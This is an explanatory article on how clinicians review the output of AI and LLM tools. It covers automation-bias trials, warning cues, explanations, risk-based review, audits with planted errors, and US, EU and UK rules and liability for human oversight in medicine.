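*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint by the team behind the planted-error trial in Pakistan, reports the trial of warning cues mentioned earlier. In it, 72 physicians each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

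Three LLMs rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average set the light's colour. Under the trial's registered plan, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. With a benchmark accuracy of 90%, for example, ratings of 80%, 85% and 90% would produce a red light, while 90%, 95% and 100% would produce an orange one.

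The 7.6-point gain is an average over sound and flawed recommendations. If all of it came from the three flawed ones, the cues raised scores on those cases by about 15 points. But the cues may also have discouraged physicians from following some sound advice, which the average would not show. The physicians saw both cues together, so we can't tell whether the traffic light or the reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy had the larger effect.

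The planted errors probably made the warning system look better than it would in a clinic. The LLMs were rating mistakes that the researchers had introduced, whereas in ordinary use a wrong recommendation is the model's own best answer. One of the three planned raters was GPT-5.1, the same model that wrote the advice, and it might well rate its own mistake as sound. LLMs from other companies could make the same mistake, especially if the same fact is missing from their input. For example, if nobody gave them the scanned letter about the penicillin reaction of the woman with a cough, all three could give the amoxicillin advice a green light.

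A wrong output marked green matters most if clinicians stop checking green outputs. Suppose a doctor receives 100 outputs, ten of them wrong, and catches 60% of the errors in the outputs she checks. Without a warning system, she checks 50 at random and catches three errors on average. With a warning system, she checks only the outputs marked red, so she misses any error marked green.

| Warning system | Wrong outputs marked red | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
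|---|---|---|---|
| None (50 random checks) | – | 3 | 7 |
| Good | 8 of 10 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Shares the AI's blind spots | 2 of 10 | 1.2 | 8.8 |

The good system catches more errors, and saves time as long as it marks fewer than 50 outputs red. The poor one is worse than having no warnings. Under these assumptions, the warnings help only if they mark more than half of the wrong outputs, because the doctor would have checked half anyway. Reserving green for complete confidence should reduce false greens, but if nearly everything is then orange or red, the colours do little to direct her attention.

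Warnings take little time to read, but following them up takes longer. The planned session allowed about 75 minutes for six cases, or 12.5 minutes each, which is most of a 15-minute visit. A doctor with less time might see the red light but not have time to investigate.

### Explanations

Many experiments have found that explanations don't reliably help people catch an AI's errors. In principle, an explanation should help a clinician do this if it gives a reason the clinician can test. For example, a doctor who learns that an AI rated a patient as high-risk because of one blood result can ask whether the laboratory made a mistake.

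The best-known test is a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023). *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from LLMs, reports that systematically biased AI advice in this study made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. It also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree with the suggested diagnosis more often, even though the explanations contained errors.

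Later papers give little reason to expect better results from explanations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites research on heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. The heatmaps led radiologists to defer faster to the AI's diagnoses, whether those were correct or not. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of explanations on reliance as mixed and inconsistent across studies.

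A more detailed explanation gives clinicians more to test. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that estimates a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year, or the risk of preterm birth in a multiple pregnancy. The tool charts how the risk has changed between visits, lists the measurements that contributed most, and uses an LLM to summarize the findings. Sixteen clinicians each assessed five cases with the tool and five with a static summary of the patient's data.

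The explanations exposed some mistakes. For example, the LLM cited digestive disease as a risk factor even though its value in the data was zero, and a chief physician said doctors can't trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense. But an explanation reveals an error only if the reasoning looks wrong to the person reading it. With the tool, clinicians' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5. Their accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5% among the eight whose results the researchers could compare, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

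Senior clinicians inspected individual points on the risk chart more than three times as often as junior ones. Their average time per case rose from 114 seconds without the tool to 132 with it, while juniors' fell from 111 to 75. Only three juniors had usable recordings, and neither change in time was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, the tool saved time mainly for the clinicians who checked its reasoning least. The study compared the whole tool with no AI, so it can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the risk estimates.

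Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues suggest giving clinicians information to reason with instead of a recommendation and its justification. They worked with six intensive care teams and asked 25 physicians to think aloud about difficult sepsis cases while using several prototypes. Some prototypes showed unusual features of the case or what other clinicians had done for similar patients, which prompted physicians to consider alternatives or resolve contradictions. Such displays could direct attention to the hard part of a case, but a think-aloud study can't show whether patients would receive better treatment.

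### Asking for the clinician's judgment first

Asking clinicians to answer before they see the AI's answer gives them something to compare it with. Researchers call this and other deliberate obstacles to quick acceptance "cognitive forcing functions". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such obstacles reduced over-reliance among lay participants, who tended to dislike the most effective designs. Answering first also reduced over-reliance in the experiments with sick aliens described earlier.

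The evidence from clinicians is less encouraging. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI gave either the first or second opinion on a case. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. This suggests that seeing the AI's answer first needn't make doctors worse overall, but the average results don't show which order helps them resist wrong advice.

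Chanda and colleagues gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin disease. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an LLM tool that cites its sources, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although some of the increase may have come from thinking about the question twice. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of these (35%) the physician switched to a wrong answer. Answering first may have prevented some errors of this kind, though not all, but the study had no comparison group that saw CORA's answer from the start.

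Pathologists in the time-pressure experiment also gave their own estimates before seeing the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimates then moved theirs to the wrong side of the threshold 38 times and to the right side 29 times. But the pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and may barely have remembered them, so this is a weak test of asking for a judgment immediately before showing the AI's.

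The main drawback of answering first is that clinicians have to do the task themselves. This is reasonable for a mammogram that a radiologist has to read anyway, but it makes no sense for an AI scribe, because a doctor who writes the note first doesn't need the draft. A doctor could write down just a working diagnosis before opening an AI's advice. This would take a few seconds and keep at least that part of the judgment independent.

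Making clinicians request advice is another obstacle, but it has the same drawback as Penda's button, which overconfident clinicians may never press.

### Links from a statement to its source

Zhu and colleagues propose linking each point in an LLM's summary to the patient data behind it, so a doctor can check the point without searching the record. They did not test this design. They also warn that a tool that needs constant, laborious auditing will become a burden, and suggest showing a short summary first, with details available on request or when something looks abnormal.

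Chanda and colleagues tested links to medical literature. Physicians had to judge whether each source CORA cited supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own. The table shows what physicians did when they and CORA had initially disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | Physician found at least one source supportive | Physician found none supportive |
|---|---|---|
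| CORA right, physician wrong: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always kept their own answer when the linked sources plainly failed to support a wrong one, but they usually abandoned the right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Having to look at the evidence was therefore not enough to protect them. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a source on the right disease or drug can look like proof even if it doesn't contain the fact that settles the question. They also cite research in which even randomly chosen citations raised lay people's trust in LLM answers.

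The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Physicians also rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and those already persuaded by it may have rated its sources generously. Agreement with the answer may therefore have partly caused the apparent support, rather than resulted from it.

Chanda and colleagues recommend tests of tools that distinguish a source that proves the answer from one that only covers the same subject. A warning that the search found only weak evidence might also help. Links to the recording of a visit may be safer than links to literature, because the recording is direct evidence of what the patient said.

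### More reviewers for riskier cases

The designs above try to help a clinician notice which outputs need checking. Hospitals can also decide this in advance by assigning more people to some cases, as the Swedish MASAI trial did for mammograms.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes software that gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The paper's counts work out at about 1.2 readings per woman, compared with 2.1 under standard double reading.

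A single reader could miss cancers in the lower-scoring mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results, which count the cancers that emerged between screening rounds. Screening detected 80.5% of all cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the comparison group, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both. Cancers between rounds were no more common with AI. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, which excluded the 20% increase that the researchers had set as the limit for an acceptable result.

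The AI group's protocol never assigned a mammogram more readers than the standard one did, so the allocation of readers can't by itself explain why radiologists found more cancers. The software also helped radiologists read the mammograms by showing them the risk score from the start and marks around suspicious areas, which they turned on after reading the image themselves. They were told to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. MASAI tested these features together, so it doesn't show that a hospital could safely drop the second reader without them. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists also had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms, so less experienced readers might not do as well on their own.

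Other studies found similar benefits with different uses of AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which replacing one of two radiologists with AI did not reduce cancer detection. In a Korean study where one radiologist read each mammogram, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. The review advises against using its combined estimate, because the studies were designed to answer different questions. After Denmark's screening programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens and reading work fell by a third, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

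Mammography suits this approach unusually well. The images are similar enough for software to score them all on one scale, and follow-up eventually reveals many of the cancers that readers missed. A hospital that sorted AI-drafted notes by risk would first need a score that predicted errors. It would also seldom find out which low-risk notes were wrong, because symptoms left out of a note aren't recorded in a registry as cancers are.

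### Review that tapers off in Utah

Utah is testing a different way to reduce human effort, in which physicians review all of an AI system's decisions at first and fewer as it gains a track record. The system, from the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It checks for new warning signs and drug interactions, then sends approved renewals straight to a pharmacy. It refers unusual or uncertain cases to a clinician (Medical Economics, 2026).

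In the plan HLTH (2026) describes, a clinician reviews the first 250 renewals and then a 10% sample, until eventually only random audits remain. Medical Economics and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* say the 250 reviews apply to each class of drug, which is a much stronger safeguard than 250 in total. After the first 250 in each class, no human reviews most renewals before they are issued, and only some are checked afterwards.

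If a physician checked 250 renewals and found no errors, and would have recognized any, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, 10,000 later renewals would include 120 errors. Reviewing a 10% sample would catch about 12 of them, possibly after patients had started taking the medicine. Sampling helps Utah judge whether the system is safe enough to continue, but it gives little protection to any one patient.

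Referring uncertain cases to physicians and checking a random sample of the rest work best together. Referral concentrates physicians' time on cases the AI is uncertain about, but it misses those where the AI is confident and wrong. A random sample includes some of these cases because selection doesn't depend on the AI's confidence.

Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). This figure alone can't justify ending review. If 99% of renewal requests were safe, a system that approved every request would also agree with a perfect physician 99% of the time, and it would approve all the unsafe ones.

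### Audits and planted errors

Audits of finished work can show how many errors reach patients, but not whether clinicians are catching any. If an audit finds errors in 4% of signed notes, the AI scribe may have made errors in 4% of its drafts, with clinicians catching none, or in 10% of its drafts, with clinicians catching 60% of them. A hospital needs to know which, because the review is useless in the first case but prevents most errors in the second.

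One way to test whether a design directs checking to the outputs that need it is to keep the original drafts and have someone independent check both the drafts and the final versions. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If 1% of drafts are wrong, an auditor has to check about 2,000 to find 20 errors, which would take 167 hours at five minutes each.

A quicker method is to plant 20 known errors in a hospital's drafts over several months and count the ones that clinicians correct. If they corrected 12, the catch rate would be 60%, although with so few errors the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. That is too imprecise to rank individual doctors, but it would distinguish a department that catches most errors from one that catches almost none.

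The trials in Pakistan planted errors in written cases, where they couldn't harm anyone. A hospital that planted errors in live records would have to correct every missed error before it affected a patient. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones, including omissions, or the test would overstate how well review works. Clinicians who know about the tests may check more carefully, which would bias the measurement but could also make patients safer.

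Before hospitals buy a new tool, studies of it could measure the same thing. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of LLMs in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure. They recommend reporting results separately for cases where the clinician and the tool disagree, and especially for those where the tool is wrong.

### Thirty minutes for sixty outputs

Suppose a clinician has 30 minutes to review 60 AI outputs. Spreading the time evenly allows 30 seconds for each, while concentrating it on the ten riskiest allows three minutes for each of those and none for the other 50. This invented comparison assumes that:

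- six of the 60 outputs are wrong, and all six errors would do equal harm
- a 30-second check catches 20% of errors and a three-minute check catches 80%
- the risk ranking puts four of the six errors among the top ten.

In this example, spreading the time catches 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 errors on average, while concentrating it catches 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Errors caught by spreading | Errors caught by concentrating |
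|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Ranking no better than chance (one error in the top ten) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Errors easy to spot (a 30-second check catches 60%) | 3.6 | 3.2 |

If all errors are equally harmful, concentration wins when

share of errors among the riskiest outputs > catch rate of a short check ÷ catch rate of a long check

With the original assumptions, the ranking has to put more than 20 ÷ 80 = 25% of the errors in the top ten. Chance would put 17% there, so even a mediocre ranking is good enough. If a short check catches 60% of errors, the ranking has to put more than 75% of them in the top ten. A short check may be enough for a wrong sex or an implausible dose, which a doctor can spot at a glance, but it is much less likely to reveal an omission that the doctor can find only by listening to the recording.

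Concentrating the checking time can also prevent less harm than spreading it if the ranking misses the most harmful error. Suppose one of the two errors outside the top ten is a missing penicillin allergy, 20 times as harmful as each of the others. If each of the others counts as one unit of harm, the six errors add up to 25. Spreading the time prevents 20% of that, or 5 units, while concentrating it still prevents only 3.2. A hospital should therefore rank outputs by how much harm an error would do as well as by how likely one is.

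The clinician could also spend 27 minutes on the nine riskiest outputs and three minutes on one chosen at random from the rest. If about 4% of the rest are wrong, this random check would find an error only about once every 31 batches. But without it, the hospital might not discover which errors its ranking misses until a patient is harmed.

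## What do the law and employers expect of the clinician who checks?

Clinicians who sign an AI-drafted note or follow AI advice are usually legally responsible for it, even if their hospital concentrates checking on other, riskier outputs. In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a tool's advice helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the tool as a medical device.

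### Four criteria for avoiding device regulation

A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on which software qualifies. Two law firms' summaries, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), describe the four criteria in the law. In plain terms, exempt software has to meet all of them:

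1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

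The software that reordered the X-rays in the example of the woman with a cough fails the first criterion, even if its scores are easy to check. An LLM tool built to recommend antibiotics could meet the first three criteria, so its status would depend on the fourth.

Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but its maker has to follow the rules for devices, which may mean showing FDA evidence that it is safe and effective. In effect, the exemption lets the clinician's review replace FDA's. But the fourth criterion concerns what the software enables and what its maker intends, so a tool can meet it even if no clinician ever looks at the evidence.

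### What FDA changed in January 2026

Under FDA's 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions could not meet the third criterion. The 2026 guidance dropped that condition, but *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, explains that FDA moved the issue to the fourth criterion. Many people had taken the change to mean that urgent tools could escape regulation. The training provider CITI Program says FDA moved the issue because clinicians may not have time to review the basis for urgent advice. Cooley adds that FDA now discusses automation bias under the fourth criterion.

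According to an article in the National Law Review, one passage still places time-critical software under the third criterion, perhaps by oversight. The article also notes that FDA will consider how automated the software is, as well as how urgent the decision is, when judging whether a clinician can review its advice.

Hardian Health quotes an FDA example in which a tool that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event within a day still counts as a device, and FDA will continue to oversee it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, add that such a tool needs FDA's review before it goes on sale. Even if the tool lists every factor behind its prediction, a doctor who has to decide at once may not be able to examine them. The same reasoning seems to apply to sepsis alerts.

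Suppose software compares a patient's record with a guideline and suggests a cholesterol-lowering drug, showing the guideline and the test results it used. The decision isn't urgent, so the doctor can look at both and discuss the drug at the next appointment. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists guideline matching and reminders about preventive care among the functions that may fall outside device rules.

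These examples are based on how soon the patient needs a decision, not how busy the doctor is. A family doctor with fifteen minutes per patient may have no more time to open the cholesterol guideline than a hospital doctor has to examine the heart-attack prediction. The guidance recognizes that lack of time can make review unrealistic, but its examples don't cover the ordinary shortage of time in a full clinic.

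Two other changes could affect checking. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Clinical Decision Support CDS Guide*, a trade publication, reports that FDA won't enforce device rules against software for offering a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software is otherwise exempt. Software that summarizes information or drafts reports for a clinician to review may also fall outside the device rules. An AI scribe's exemption could therefore depend on a review that clinicians often rush.

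Cooley and Covington say FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing the 2022 version, while MedDeviceGuide says FDA revised it on 29 January. FDA's page marks the guidance as final, so it is in force, but the page gives the date only as "January 2026" and doesn't confirm a second version on the 29th.

### The US retreat from AI transparency and user testing

Clinicians and hospitals can judge a tool better if they know how its developer built and tested it. American rules had required developers to disclose some of this for predictive tools supplied with certified electronic records. The disclosure, called a "model card", covered the tool's intended use, target patients, known risks, training data and outside validation, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

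The government's health IT office, now called ONC, once promoted these disclosures. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!", meaning the information on the card. In December 2025, the office proposed abolishing the requirement as part of a plan to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria.

That proposal is now a final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), usually called HTI-5. ONC published it on 28 October 2026, and most of the changes to decision support take effect on 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC removed only 14 criteria but abolished model cards as proposed. ONC also ended developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools under the certification programme.

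ONC also weakened its requirement for user-centred design. Developers used to have to test how safely people could use the finished software and report the results, but under the new rule they only have to attest that they meet the design requirement. ONC kept a separate criterion on quality management, so developers still have some certified duties, but hospitals can no longer rely on the programme for user-test results. Such tests might show that users accept a dangerous default or can't find the evidence behind an alert.

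ONC dropped model cards partly because developers said most clinical users didn't engage with the information. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* says the office also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. It is believable that a doctor in the middle of a visit would get little from a model card. But low use at the bedside doesn't show that the disclosure was useless, because a hospital committee could read a card once before buying a tool for thousands of clinicians.

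ONC's reasoning also raises a question about FDA's fourth criterion. If clinicians rarely open information about how a tool works, it's hard to see why being able to review the basis for its recommendations should offer much protection. A model card describes the tool in general, while FDA's criterion concerns the basis for its recommendations, but both safeguards work only if someone reads the information.

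The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals and clinicians objected that removing standard disclosures would leave them to vet AI themselves, as Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but has not committed to new transparency requirements.

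Hospitals can still use their contracts to demand the information. A large academic centre has lawyers and data scientists to do this, while a small practice may have to accept what the vendor offers. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) notes that ONC expects developers to invest their savings in innovation rather than lower their prices. Hospitals may therefore have to pay for more vetting without paying less for the software.

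### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

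This goes further than FDA's fourth criterion because it gives duties to both the developer and the hospital. But people can be aware of automation bias and still be unable to resist it, as the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan showed. Article 14 also sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that overseers must catch. It requires two people to verify a result only for certain systems that identify people by biometric data, such as faces, and not for systems that give medical advice.

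None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include the triage of emergency patients. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, including many medical devices. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may not count as high-risk.

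### NHS England's guidance on AI scribes

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (2025) requires clinicians to review the scribe's output and correct it where necessary before anyone acts on it. It requires their employers to assess clinical safety and data protection before introducing the product, to train staff, and to monitor the product in use.

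NHS England's guidance treats a scribe that summarizes a consultation as likely to be a medical device, unlike one that only transcribes speech. MedDeviceGuide describes a less strict approach in the United States, where a clinician's review may help keep such software outside the device rules. NHS England also warns organizations that they may still be liable for claims arising from a scribe's use. Doctors who are told to review every note may still lack the time to do so.

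### Who is liable for a wrong note or wrong advice?

Courts have decided few malpractice cases about this kind of AI, so lawyers mostly apply the ordinary rules of negligence. A patient generally has to show that the clinician took less care than a reasonable colleague would have, and that this caused harm.

In the invented case of the woman with a cough, suppose her doctor signs the note that says "no blood in sputum". Months later, another doctor relies on it and delays the scan that would have found a cancer. The first doctor can't avoid responsibility by saying that the AI scribe wrote the sentence, because signing the note made it part of the doctor's own record. But the patient would still have to prove that a correct note would have led to an earlier scan, and that the delay harmed her.

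If the doctor instead follows the LLM's advice and prescribes amoxicillin, the patient may have a stronger case. A reasonable doctor asks about allergies before prescribing penicillin, whatever the source of the advice, and the warning letter was in her record.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, work through combinations of right and wrong AI advice under American law. They conclude that doctors are generally safest legally when they follow the accepted standard of care, even if the AI correctly recommended something else. This gives doctors a reason to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, and discourages them from following unusual advice, whether good or bad. The standard could change as AI becomes common, and a doctor might one day be negligent for not using it.

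The doctor isn't the only possible defendant.

| Party | Why it might be liable | What makes a claim difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Signed the note or followed the advice without reasonable care | The patient has to prove that reasonable care would have prevented the harm |
| Employer | Is responsible for its employees' negligence, or chose, tested or staffed the tool badly | Some doctors are not employees, and bad management can be hard to link to one injury |
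| Developer | Sold a defective product or gave inadequate warnings | Some courts hesitate to treat software as a product, and the developer can blame the clinician's review |

Contracts between hospitals and developers can also determine who pays for an error. If a contract makes the hospital responsible for reviewing every output, the developer may be able to make the hospital pay for an error that no busy clinician could realistically have found. In the EU, a revised product liability directive explicitly treats software as a product, which should make claims against developers easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

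A clinician who is liable doesn't always have to pay personally. In England, an NHS hospital normally covers claims against its employees. A doctor can still face a complaint, an investigation by the regulator and the distress of having harmed a patient.

### Do employers allow time for review?

None of the rules above sets aside time for checking. They require clinicians to review outputs, or developers to make review possible, but leave schedules and productivity targets to employers. Studies of AI scribes seldom report whether employers changed either, so nobody can say how many clinicians have protected time for review.

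The available figures suggest that employers should be careful about filling the time a scribe saves. In the five-system American study, access to a scribe reduced documentation time by an average of 16 minutes for every eight hours of appointments. Adding one half-hour appointment a day would take up almost twice that time, so clinicians would have to shorten other visits, review notes more quickly or work later.

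Pay can have a similar effect. Many American employers tie doctors' pay partly to the work they bill for. Another visit adds to that billed work, but ten minutes spent finding an invented allergy in an AI-written note doesn't. An employer could count review as clinical work, or lower the target number of visits when it introduces a tool whose output needs checking.

A full clinic doesn't usually excuse a doctor who fails to take reasonable care. But the clinic's schedule may help a patient show that the employer was negligent too. If a hospital's records show that doctors had 20 seconds to review each note, the hospital would struggle to argue that it had a working system of human review.

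### Is the clinician a safeguard or someone to blame?

Supporters of human review argue that a responsible clinician has to make the decision. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, took this position in 2024, saying that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

The best argument for this view is that the clinician can find out things the software was never given. The clinician can notice that a patient is frightened, learn that she can't climb the stairs at home, and ask whether she would accept a treatment. A patient can also hold a clinician to account for a decision by asking for an explanation, complaining or suing, but can't hold software to account.

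By contrast, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark* that health systems are relying on clinicians to notice AI's errors even though people are poor at staying vigilant when a system is usually right. The studies of planted errors described earlier support this argument.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that such arrangements can shift blame for an automated system's failure onto its human operator. This protects the system and the organization behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots lost control. They received much of the blame, although automation had given them few chances to practise flying by hand in those conditions.

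*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people often can't do the oversight these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. His study isn't about medicine, but the promise of oversight could also make it easier for a hospital to adopt a flawed tool.

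For example, suppose a hospital buys a tool that makes errors in 5% of its outputs because it believes clinicians will catch 90% of them, leaving errors in 0.5% of outputs. If clinicians actually catch 30%, errors remain in 3.5% of outputs, seven times as many as the hospital expected. A tool that made errors in 2% of outputs might have been a better choice, even with no review. The clinicians do make the chosen tool safer, but the hospital chose the wrong tool because it overestimated how many errors they would catch.

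Supporters of human review can reply that catching 30% of errors is much better than catching none. Poor checking may be a reason to give clinicians more time and better evidence rather than remove them. Someone also has to decide what to do when an alert conflicts with what the patient says, and nobody has shown that software can do this safely in general.

Critics can accept all of this and still object to how employers and developers use the clinician's signature. A doctor with 20 seconds to check an output has little chance to use what they know about the patient. Holding that doctor responsible doesn't guarantee more careful checking, as the small experiment on choosing job applicants suggested.

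The critics have the stronger case on whether review catches errors, and the supporters on who should make decisions about a patient. These positions are compatible because a doctor can keep the authority to reject AI advice even if the hospital doesn't treat the doctor's signature as proof that the advice was safe.

Green proposes requiring organizations to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that their plan for human oversight works before they rely on it. A hospital could get that evidence by testing clinicians with planted errors. If they caught few of them, the hospital would know it had to improve the tool or the conditions for review. If it did neither, it would be hard to justify blaming only the clinician who missed the next error.
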